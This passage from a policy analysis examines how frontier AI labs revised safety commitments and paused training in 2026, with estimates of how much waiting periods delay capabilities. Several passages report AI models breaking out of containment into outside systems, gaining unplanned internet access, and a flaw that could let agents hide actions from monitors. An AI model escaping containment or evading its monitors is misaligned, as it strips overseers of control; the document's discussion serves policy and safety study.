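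The ambiguity justifies rewriting the thresholds, but not dropping the promise to pause. Anthropic could have promised to pause whenever it could not make a strong case that a model was safe, which is roughly what it now recommends to the whole industry. It declined to do this alone because of competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that such commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators.

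Anthropic changed its policy before the conditions for a pause were met, so it did not refuse a pause it had promised. By its own account, it had not yet faced a situation in which it would have to pause while others carried on, but it thought one was likely enough to prepare for.

People disagree about how firm the promise ever was. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone who had pushed for the change argued that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if other labs didn't make similar commitments, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people a different impression. A critic replying on LessWrong wrote that Anthropic employees had said "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company.

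Both accounts can be true, because the text left Anthropic a way out but some of its employees spoke as though it didn't. A promise like that can impress recruits as much as a binding one would. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, still prefers what the company did to keeping the promise on paper and quietly breaking it, or to changing the policy just before a release.

Anthropic has since made some parts of the policy stricter and others looser. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July, it stopped sharing unredacted reports with all staff who had regular clearance and promised to share them with at least 200 employees instead. The July version was still current in early December, according to Anthropic (2026).

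The new policy relies heavily on public goals that don't bind Anthropic. One was to build an internal system for attacking its own filters that found more flaws than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic finished it in October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). So a lab can meet a demanding goal that doesn't bind it, but Anthropic had chosen one it thought it could probably achieve, and it didn't have to hold back any model until the goal was met.

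Anthropic has also accepted a delay it hadn't promised. In November, it put off its next frontier model by six weeks, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Amodei presented the delay as one of several voluntary steps towards the laws he wants. A lab that won't promise to pause may still pause when it sees a reason, but outsiders can't know in advance when it will.

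### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay, which depends on what its competitors are doing. The table gives the policy's three cases. In it, "highly capable" means roughly "able to double the speed of AI progress".

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
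| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it is safe | To delay until its own models are at least as safe |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic therefore promises to delay when it is far ahead or when all of its rivals are careful, but not when a careless rival is close behind. That is the situation that worries critics of the race, and the one in which a delay would hurt Anthropic most. Since April 2026, Anthropic has stated in the policy that it may pause in other cases too, and in a later version it adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so. The promise in the last row of the table even has the cost of a safeguard written into it.

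In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the risk for everyone, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm. To use the clause, OpenAI has to confirm that the release has happened, conclude that lowering its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

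OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's when nobody knows exactly what rivals are doing, which is most of the time. OpenAI's safeguards stay in place until it can confirm that a rival has released something dangerous, whereas Anthropic's promise to delay takes effect only once it has clear evidence that it is ahead or that its rivals are careful. However, OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

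OpenAI's clause could still weaken safeguards across the industry. If a careless lab offered 20% of the protection that OpenAI considers necessary, OpenAI could drop to 30% and remain more protective than its rival. A third lab with a similar rule could then cite both to justify its own reduction. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but each lab can argue that its own small reduction adds little to the existing danger. Race models predict this sort of behaviour when labs copy one another.

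Anthropic's policy allows it to release a model while admitting that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk on everyone, which its older commitment was meant to rule out. If the company wants to go ahead mainly because its rivals' models are already dangerous, it must explain its reasoning, and both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. These requirements make the policy stricter than Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the AI Safety Index panel, suggested when he accused companies of planning to release models "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

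### Why labs fall short

Cost explains the largest retreats from these promises well. Labs have kept publishing information about their models, and Anthropic paid for filters that used a good deal of compute. Labs have fallen short on promises to set aside a fifth of a lab's chips for safety work and to pause even if rivals continue. Anthropic named competition as a reason for its retreat on pausing.

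Low priority explains better than cost why companies neglected inexpensive promises, such as bug bounties. But the two are hard to separate, since a company that cares little about a safeguard will consider almost any expense too high. OpenAI could have given its Superalignment team the compute it had promised, but it preferred to use the chips for other things.

Labs in a hurry are likely to keep their promises late, as they did with model cards. Vague wording is likely to lead to arguments about whether a lab broke a promise at all, as it did with OpenAI's 20% compute pledge and Google's model card. A company that isn't sure it can spare the time or resources to keep a promise has good reason to leave the terms open, which may be why the wording is vague.

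The claim that a rule was badly designed is the easiest to abuse, but readers can check whether the lab replaced the rule with one that gives at least as much protection, as a lab that has learned something should. Anthropic's longer interval between tests might pass this check if the later tests really were better. Its narrower security standard is more doubtful, because Anthropic didn't replace the part it removed. The risk reports introduced with the 2026 policy may give the public more information than the old thresholds did, but they don't require the company to wait for anything.

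Better drafting would make future promises easier to judge. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. OpenAI could have defined its 20% as a share of the chips it used each quarter, listed the kinds of research that counted, and published the figure. The team would then have known by the end of 2023 whether it was getting the promised share.

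## What happened when labs accepted delays in 2026

OpenAI's promise of compute was so vague that nobody could say exactly when the company had broken it. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised more clearly that once a model reached the Critical level of danger, it would require safeguards during development, even if they delayed the model. The company had to start acting on that promise in August 2026. By the end of November, both OpenAI and Anthropic had postponed training and held back models because of safety concerns.

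The delays labs accepted in 2026 are the closest thing to an experiment on how much a slowdown hurts a lab, but they stopped quite different kinds of work.

| Lab | When | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs and research that met new security rules |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | Security work, including simulated attacks by AI agents |
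| Anthropic | November to January at the earliest | Pre-training of the next model | Work on existing models |
| Anthropic | First 14 days after training a new frontier model | Use of that model to make future models more capable | Its use for safety and security |
| Anthropic | Announced 30 November, with no end date | General release of new frontier models | Development and internal use |

Anthropic's pause on releases mainly affects customers. The other four delays can hold up the next model.

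### Astra and the two-week pause

OpenAI began slowing down in July, weeks before it announced a pause. Immediately after its models broke into Hugging Face, it stopped running frontier models on its research computers in any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI wrote in August that it fairly quickly restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

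On 7 August the company gave a second reason for caution, saying it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had critical cyber capabilities. It would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards and pause any internal activity that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) later reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra was a Critical risk, but OpenAI itself wrote only that Astra "may meet" the threshold. OpenAI therefore accepted a delay before it had proof of the risk, which is to its credit.

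On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it attacked its own research systems to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many research jobs involving Astra or cyberattacks had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems. Smaller training runs continued, partly so the company could see how the models behaved before it tried the largest one. OpenAI did not announce any halt to pre-training.

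Fortune called this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reported that the company had tightened its controls in June as its models approached the top danger level for biology, and predicted that commercial pressure would be the real test of the new pause. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters that the company also had to prepare for similar models from other developers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). If he is right, a pause at OpenAI gives defenders extra time only until its rivals build similar models.

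OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs to the secure systems first, so the repairs probably delayed capability research longer than safety research. That would also have given safety work some time to catch up, which is the purpose of pacing.

OpenAI wrote that the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how much money or how many days. It quantified only the compute used for monitoring, which is roughly 20% of the compute used by the model activity being monitored. A detector checks every token a model produces during training and testing with tools, then passes anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which analyze the model's actions and any available reasoning. If they find a likely breach of an important security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false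 alarm.

That overhead is far higher than the 1% or so that Anthropic estimated for its newest customer filter, although both systems start with a simple check and use more compute only on suspicious cases. In the earlier example of a lab whose agents use half of its research compute, a 20% overhead would stretch 90 days of work to about 99 unless the lab bought more chips. After about five months, monitoring would have delayed the lab by two weeks, as much as the August pause did. The overhead varies a lot between jobs, and OpenAI may well find ways to reduce it, as Anthropic did with its filters. But a lab measuring how much its safeguards slow it down should probably focus more on ongoing monitoring than on temporary pauses.

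Anthropic saw no need to follow OpenAI, saying its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported this response and noted that neither company was actually stopping. Three months later, Anthropic decided it also needed more time.

### Eleven days in September

OpenAI halted work again on 20 September, after a misconfigured system gave a research model limited internet access. This halt was broader than the one in August because it covered evaluation as well as training. Staff also appear to have lost access to the most advanced models for their own work, according to a Reuters report on the restart carried by KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

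Those two parts of the halt would have slowed OpenAI by different amounts. A training run that stops for 11 days finishes 11 days late, unless the lab can speed it up afterwards. Researchers who lose their best AI assistant can go back to an older one. If they still work at 90% of their usual speed, they lose about one day of work over the 11 days.

OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. The company fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), another Reuters report. The agents also found a security flaw in a widely used data compression tool, and its developers released corrected versions. This partly answers Amodei's old question about what anyone would do with extra time, by showing that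 a lab with capable models can find and repair real weaknesses in less than two weeks.

It is unclear whether OpenAI found enough of its vulnerabilities. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new ones from a trial review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI alone decided when its defences were good enough to restart.

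The halt led to lasting changes. OpenAI has cut off internet access for frontier training altogether, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. A model that has to learn to use websites must presumably practise on copies, which someone has to build. Building them probably delays the first few training runs more than later ones, since a lab can reuse a good copy.

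On 28 September, while the halt was still on, OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases. It described them as an aspiration and admitted that matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. If a lab must complete a safety case before continuing a run, the time spent writing it delays the run. The lab could avoid most of that delay by preparing the document during the previous phase of training, as long as later changes to the model don't make the evidence out of date.

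In November, OpenAI divided its safeguards into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model has to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it goes to customers. The second review delays customers' access, but the first matters more for the pace of development because staff use new models to help build the next ones.

Even short reviews add up. Suppose a lab needs 90 days of work to finish each model, and work on the next one stops for six days while reviewers decide whether staff may use the new model. The reviews would take about 23 days a year, almost as long as OpenAI's two pauses combined. Work probably wouldn't stop completely during a review, so the actual delay would be shorter, but it would recur every year.

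### Anthropic's delay to its next model

Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, because it had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for them than it then had. Amodei announced the decision on 30 November and said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. He added that Anthropic could wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

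Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American labs are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. By his figures, the delay uses up half of a three-month lead over an American rival, or between 12% and 23% of the lead over China. This assumes that rivals keep working at full speed and that Anthropic makes no progress by other means.

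A six-week delay also sets a lab back further than it used to. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that rate, a lab that loses six weeks loses about as much progress as it would have made in twelve weeks the year before. METR's researchers thought much of the acceleration came from AI itself.

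*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quoted the announcement on LessWrong, where some readers wondered whether Anthropic was giving up anything. A commenter called Archimedes asked whether the company had just finished pre-training some models and would have spent those weeks on later phases of training anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that someone would probably blow the whistle if Anthropic used such a public statement as cover for racing ahead.

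An outright bluff is less likely because Anthropic's prospectus also disclosed a delay of more than a month to pre-training, possibly the same one, and a company that misleads its shareholders can end up in court. But Archimedes's point about the chips is reasonable, since Amodei said when pre-training would start but did not say the computers would stand idle until then. If Anthropic uses them for more reinforcement learning on its existing models, those models will keep improving during the delay. The next generation would still arrive later, though perhaps by less than six weeks if the lab used the time to prepare better data or fix problems that would have interrupted the run.

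The staff transfers are harder to dismiss as part of a natural cycle. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, according to Parekh, and the more than 100 now following them include several of the most senior people. They come from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running trained models), the teams Rojas described as dedicated to pushing the frontier. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on LessWrong, cited these moves as a reason to see the announcement as more than a delay. If the researchers stay in their new posts, the transfers could slow Anthropic for longer than the postponed start does.

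### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's waiting period applies to any new model that advances the frontier, but employees can use the model immediately for safety and security work. The period could get longer over time, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, as Parekh noted, but Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, between a sixth and a quarter of that. The gap fits the argument from competition, since a legal requirement would hold back Anthropic's rivals too. But critics such as Häggström can object that Amodei has settled for much less than he thinks is necessary.

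The exemption for safety work makes practical sense. Anthropic used its own models to find many of the more than 18,000 security issues it fixed in its systems. A ban on all use of a new model would have slowed such work along with everything else.

But the exemption works only if Anthropic can tell the two kinds of research apart. A model that finds errors in the company's training software makes the next training run both safer and more efficient. Someone has to decide whether that counts as safety work, probably under pressure from colleagues who want to use the best model. Anthropic could reduce the problem by publishing examples of what it allowed and refused during each wait.

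Embedded evaluators could also help, since they can watch what employees do with a new model. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic's evaluators have permanent access. They need not delay anything unless a manager decides to wait for their opinion.

Amodei described Anthropic's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Parekh. An experiment is easier to start because the lab can stop if it goes badly, but it is also easier to abandon for the wrong reasons. Anthropic would learn more from the 14-day wait if it wrote down beforehand what results would lead it to extend, keep or end the wait. For instance, it could record how many research projects the wait delayed and by how long, and whether the safety staff found anything during that time that changed how the company used the model.

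### Finished models held back

Labs have been more willing to delay releases than training, and they began delaying releases earlier. In February 2025, a trial suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Anthropic held the model back for ten days until the company was satisfied that it was safe, *Time* reported a year later. The delay did not require Anthropic to stop building the model's successor.

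In 2026, labs more often chose a partial release. Axios reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were giving some models to selected partners first and slowing the release of others. A partial release loses less revenue than a complete hold, and the partners can report problems before millions of people have access. If the model is good at finding security flaws, defenders also get a chance to repair their software before attackers can use the model. The approach depends on choosing the partners well, and it favours large organisations that a lab already knows over small ones that may need the help more.

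Anthropic went further in November, when it paused general releases of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause lasts until the company's classifiers get better at catching misuse. This condition is more useful than a fixed date because it links the delay to the problem, but outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic has met it without knowing how good the classifiers must be.

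Some news reports confused this pause with the postponed training. CyberScoop's summary and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) both described a delay in releasing a model, which CyberScoop put at six weeks. Amodei's six-week delay was to the start of pre-training. The two delays affect different models, since the release pause applies to models that may already exist, while a model that starts pre-training in January won't be ready for customers until long after.

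A pause on releases can even help capability research. Chips that would have run the new model for customers are available for other work, and so are the engineers who would have prepared the launch. Anthropic would lose revenue during the pause, which could hurt its research later, but a company that has just raised a lot of money can absorb the loss for some time.

Combining a release pause with a short waiting period could also leave the public knowing less about the most advanced systems while the lab relies on them more. After 14 days, Anthropic may use a new model to build the next one, even if ordinary customers haven't seen the model because its classifiers aren't ready. Only the embedded evaluators and a few partners could then tell anyone what had changed.

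### Results after the pauses

On 18 October, 17 days after OpenAI resumed training, its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The same day it released a refutation, also by its AI, of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. By November the testing firm Artificial Analysis had published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so a model with the Astra name, like the one that had worried OpenAI in August, had reached the market.

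Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45, on the day Amodei announced the delay, about twice the gain that Reuters had reported in early trading. According to Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*, the company announced the next day that it had found a way to break a type of encryption based on mathematical problems that experts had thought too hard even for quantum computers, though the method has no practical consequences for today's security systems.

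These events show that a few weeks' delay doesn't cripple a lab. They are much weaker evidence about whether the delays slowed AI development, mainly because training takes a long time to produce results. OpenAI had probably done most of the work on the models behind its October proofs before the September halt. Anthropic hadn't yet started its delayed training run when it announced a discovery on 1 December, so the delay couldn't have prevented that discovery.

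Suppose a lab needs six months to take a model from the start of pre-training to release. If it moves the start from mid-November to early January, customers get the model in early July instead of mid-May, but an observer in December would see no difference. The effects of the 2026 delays should therefore show up in the dates and abilities of models released in 2027, by which time many other things will have changed too.

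Much of the research continued during the pauses. OpenAI kept running smaller experiments in August, and both labs could still improve existing models and write software. Pausing one project can also help another if it frees chips or people. The smooth progress afterwards may be evidence that partial pauses delay a lab only slightly, but it doesn't establish what would happen if a lab stopped all its capability research for the same period.

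The timing of these delays makes their effect even harder to judge. OpenAI slowed down because its tests suggested that Astra might be exceptionally good at cyberattacks, and a company that has just built such a model is likely to announce striking results soon afterwards whether it pauses or not. Labs therefore tend to pause when their progress is fastest, and a lab that advances quickly despite a pause may have advanced even faster without one.

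To deal with this, a researcher would ideally compare OpenAI with a similar lab that didn't pause. October provided a rough comparison. Anthropic, which had not announced a halt to training by then, independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. An internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October, according to the company's paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. That both labs reached the same result at about the same time suggests that OpenAI hadn't fallen far behind a rival that kept going.

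A single result can't show more than that. OpenAI might have reached the result several weeks earlier without its pauses, and the two companies may have used very different amounts of compute on the problem. Each can also learn from the other's publications, so a pause at one lab may slow both a little, or a breakthrough at one may help the other catch up.

Investors' reactions are even harder to interpret. Some of the rise may have been a recovery from the previous week's fall. Shareholders may have considered six weeks too short to matter, or hoped that Amodei's proposed laws would slow competitors as well. They may also have thought a careful company was less likely to cause an expensive disaster. All three views would raise the price, but only the first implies that the delay was small. Share prices reflect expected profits, and a slowdown that every lab joined could be good for profits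 and still postpone new capabilities by a year.

### What the labs say they lost

Nearly everything known about the size of these delays comes from the labs, which have reason to understate them to reassure customers and shareholders, or to overstate them to get credit for responsible behaviour. Anthropic, for example, made its announcement while facing mounting criticism from the AI safety community, as Nolan pointed out. OpenAI's "great cost and delays" could mean a few lost days on one project or a month on its most important one.

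OpenAI has since said that its halt to training and evaluation hurt its competitive position. Altman, Brockman and the company made the remark in a post proposing that labs adopt shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis on ai-today.org. At each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal leaves open where the limit lies and how a lab would pass the check.

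The request for shared rules is some, but not strong, evidence that the pauses hurt. A company that could pause without losing anything would have less need to ask others to do the same, but any company would like its competitors to accept limits, whatever its own losses.

Still, the pauses are hard to reconcile with the most extreme version of the argument from competition, in which the fastest lab takes everything and no company can risk giving up several weeks while its rivals carry on. Both companies did so, and OpenAI was still producing leading results afterwards. Perhaps short delays matter less than that argument assumes, or the labs expected the pauses to set them back by less than their full length. OpenAI may also have had little choice. After two containment failures in about two months, carrying on could have led to another accident, angry customers or government intervention,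 any of which might have taken longer to deal with than the pauses lasted.

Anthropic's postponement is the better test of whether a lab will accept a delay when nothing has gone wrong. But it was only five days old on 5 December, and no rival had yet released a better model while Anthropic waited.

Labs could make later delays much more informative with little effort. They could publish the planned and actual dates for starting or finishing a training run. They could also report how many chips sat idle during a pause and how many were used for other research. METR could repeat its estimate of Anthropic's speed in the spring, using the same method, to see whether the transfer of more than 100 employees had affected it.

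OpenAI has already published how its models' perplexity has changed over time, which is a useful step. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. If a delay slows a lab down, its scores should improve more slowly for a while. But models learn to predict text mainly during pre-training, so perplexity might not reflect OpenAI's own pauses in reinforcement learning at all. It would be a better measure of the effect of Anthropic's delay, if Anthropic published the same figures.

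## How much delay the proposed measures would cause

The delays of 2026 are too recent to have affected the release dates of later models, so the available estimates of capability delay come from simulations. The AI Futures Project has used its model of AI progress to estimate how much particular safeguards would delay certain abilities. Li Gan, the economist behind the race model described earlier, has asked what happens when a lab moves compute to safety research and who gives something up as a result.

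### From a safeguard to a date

In the AI Futures model, the ability of the best AI depends on its training compute multiplied by software efficiency, which is how much ability a lab gets from each unit of compute. Researchers raise efficiency by finding better methods. Their speed depends on how many chips they have for experiments, how much work people and AI models do, and how well they choose which experiments to run, a skill forecasters call research taste.

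In the model, a better AI does more of the research and chooses better experiments, so the lab finds the next improvement sooner, and that improvement makes the AI better still. But good ideas become harder to find, and experiments need chips no matter how many AI researchers are available to run them. Progress accelerates if the help from better AI outweighs both constraints.

The model represents a safeguard as a change to one of these inputs. A waiting period forces the lab to do its research with an older AI, and a limit on research compute leaves fewer chips for experiments and training. Larsen and Dean (2026) argue in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that to slow development, a measure must either reduce an input or make the lab use its inputs less efficiently. A filter on customers' requests does neither unless it takes chips or staff from research.

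The forecasters measure delay at two milestones. The first is an AI that matches top human researchers. A company with this AI would rather work without any human researchers than employ the world's best and have no AI. The second, which they call top-expert-dominating AI, can do nearly all white-collar work.

Both milestones may be close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect the first in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Until that update in November, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds because of METR's estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up. METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the company's historical rate, and it guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters published quickly and warned that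 their modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

### Waiting periods

On 1 December 2026, Lifland gave the group's median estimates for the waiting periods in Amodei's second essay.

| Wait before a new model may be used for capability research | Delay to AI that matches top researchers | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
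|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The 14-day figures assume that the wait continues for as long as AI is taking over research, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. Lifland assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement in a model, which he called generous. He also stressed that the figures for the longer wait are the middle of wide ranges.

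The group's median date for the second milestone is July 2027 (ronbodkin, 2026, *AI Takeoff*, LessWrong). That is about six months after the wait would start, so a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would lengthen the remaining time by more than half. The delay would still be well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for.

Gould and Bostock reach the same conclusion about superintelligence. Their figure of a 126-day delay from a 60-day wait came from the same group's model, which gives a 37-day delay for a 14-day wait.

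Their figures also suggest that longer waits cause less delay per day. Each day of the shorter wait delays superintelligence by about 2.6 days, and each day of the longer one by about 2.1. This is presumably because a long wait slows progress, so the AI that researchers are allowed to use falls less far behind the newest one than it otherwise would. At 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting, a lab would need to wait nearly six months to delay superintelligence by a year.

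Häggström calculated that a 14-day wait for each generation of models would add up to 84 days, assuming six generations before Anthropic loses control and no progress during the waits. He was trying to show how little the wait would achieve, but 84 days is three times the AI Futures estimate of four weeks for the second milestone.

Most of the gap between the estimates comes from how much research the lab does while it waits. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. During a 14-day wait, the lab still has the previous model, which works at two-thirds of the new one's speed, so it does about 9.3 days' worth of research and loses 4.7 days. Six waits then delay the lab by 28 days instead of 84. This happens to match the AI Futures figure, but their simulation has many small improvements while Häggström has six distinct generations, and his point of no return may not coincide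 with either of their milestones.

In the same example, the wait has more effect later on, when the lab builds models faster. Losing 4.7 days adds about 5% to the time needed to build the next model if that takes 90 days, but 39% if it takes 12. By then AI is also doing nearly all the research, so having to use an older version slows the lab more.

Häggström's upper limit of 84 days holds only if there are no more than six generations. He thinks there may be far fewer, in which case a lab would be delayed less, even if it stopped completely during each wait. But a lab that went through 20 models would wait 280 days under his assumptions, so the delay depends heavily on what counts as a new model.

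Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities" than before. A lab could try to avoid it by improving its models in steps too small to qualify. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a rule that would make this harder. Each version would be compared with the last model to complete a required testing period, so a series of small improvements would eventually count as a large one. The lab would file a digital fingerprint of each version with an auditor, and staff could use that version only for safety testing for a set number of days afterwards. This period might start at 10 days and rise to 90.

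Under this rule, the lab could continue training a model during the waiting period for an earlier version. annawang decided against blocking training too, because labs would then have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing and might build up unused research ideas that would let them leap ahead once the wait ended. Allowing training to continue shortens the delay. If Amodei's aim is mainly to give safety staff time with each model before it influences the next, this may be a good tradeoff, but it does less for somebody who wants superintelligence to arrive years later.

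### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training would put off the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, according to Lifland.

The main reason is that Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better methods during the six-week pause in pre-training and use what they find in the run that starts in January. The delayed model may therefore be better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November. The lab mainly loses the help that the November model would have given its researchers. If they work at 95% of their usual speed for the 42 days they are without that model, they lose about two days. At 93%, they lose about three.

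In the model, a 14-day wait slows development more than the pre-training delay does, because it happens repeatedly, including when AI does nearly all the research. The pre-training delay happens once, while human researchers still matter a great deal.

Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. One likely reason is the formula that multiplies training compute by software efficiency. It applies each new method to all the compute a lab has ever used for training, as if a discovery made in December also improved a model trained in March. But a lab has to use chips to build a new method into a model, and some methods require it to start training over. Postponing a large training run is therefore worse for a lab than the formula implies.

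Amodei called the delay "very substantial" relative to the gap between rival labs, which is a sensible comparison for a company that wants to know how long its best product will be behind. Anthropic may go several weeks in 2027 without a model it would otherwise have had. The AI Futures estimate is about when AI reaches a dangerous level. The lab may have made up most of the lost ground by then, so a delay that is substantial for the company can have a trivial effect on the date of superintelligence.

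### Taking safety compute from customers

A lab can avoid any delay to capabilities if it takes the resources for safety from something other than capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) calculates the effect of doing this, starting with a lab that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. More compute for safety has to come from capability research or from serving customers.

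If the chips needed for the safeguards come from customers' share, new abilities arrive on schedule, but customers get less service in the meantime. If they come from capability research, customers keep their share but get better models later. Slower capability research leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up before each new level of ability, but people also spend longer living with each imperfect model, which has its own risks.

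Gan assumes that a regulator is willing to let customers lose 11.5% of the value they would have received from the service over 18 months, or about two months' worth. At a constant rate, that would raise the safety share from 5% to nearly 15% and cut the customers' share from 45% to about 35%. Doing more of the safety research early works better, because knowledge gained early makes every later model safer and because customers lose less when the models they give up are weaker.

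With this early safety work, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the probability at full speed is 25% instead, it falls to 14%. In both cases, the extra safety research removes about half of the danger, which Gan adds up over the whole period as a quantity *H* and converts into a probability with the formula 1 − e^(−*H*). *H* falls from 1.39 to about 0.71 in the first case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second.

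This is the best theoretical support for the idea that labs can become much safer without slowing down. When customers gave up that much, the best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research lowered the probability of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point. But the dates stay the same by assumption, because the comparison holds the capability share at 50%, and a 51% chance of catastrophe is still high.

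Customers are also not always the best source of compute. Delay harms them a lot if the chips used for capability research can serve them as soon as that research ends. Otherwise, delay harms them much less, and it makes sense to take compute from capability research too. The best choice changes when customers can use about 63.5% of the lab's compute after the research ends.

It also changes if capability research already takes more than about 64% of the lab's compute. According to Gan, Anthropic's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, a lab like Anthropic should take some of the extra safety compute from capability research and accept the delay.

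Several other assumptions matter as much. As in the race model, Gan took the 75% risk from the AI Futures Project, along with the group's judgment that a safer regime could lower it to 40%. Gan then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would achieve this reduction. Gan also assumed that half of what a lab learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, for example because it comes from studying AI systems already in use, and that the danger ends once AI reaches the top level of ability. If the danger continued for years afterwards, 18 months of extra safety research would be a smaller part of what was needed.

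Gan treats the lab's total compute as fixed, which is reasonable for a while because labs contract for chips years ahead. Over a longer period, a lab that served its customers worse would earn less and buy fewer chips. If revenue fell by the same 11.5%, a company earning $180 million a day, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, would lose about $11 billion over 18 months. That loss would far exceed any compliance cost, and rivals could take the customers the lab neglected.

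In Gan's model, a regulator can order the change. Firms that adopted it voluntarily would have to keep to it while competing with each other, and another model suggests that this is difficult. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) studied firms that each choose once how to divide their resources between speed and safety. According to Gan's summary, when a fixed total of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed.

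### Limits on research compute

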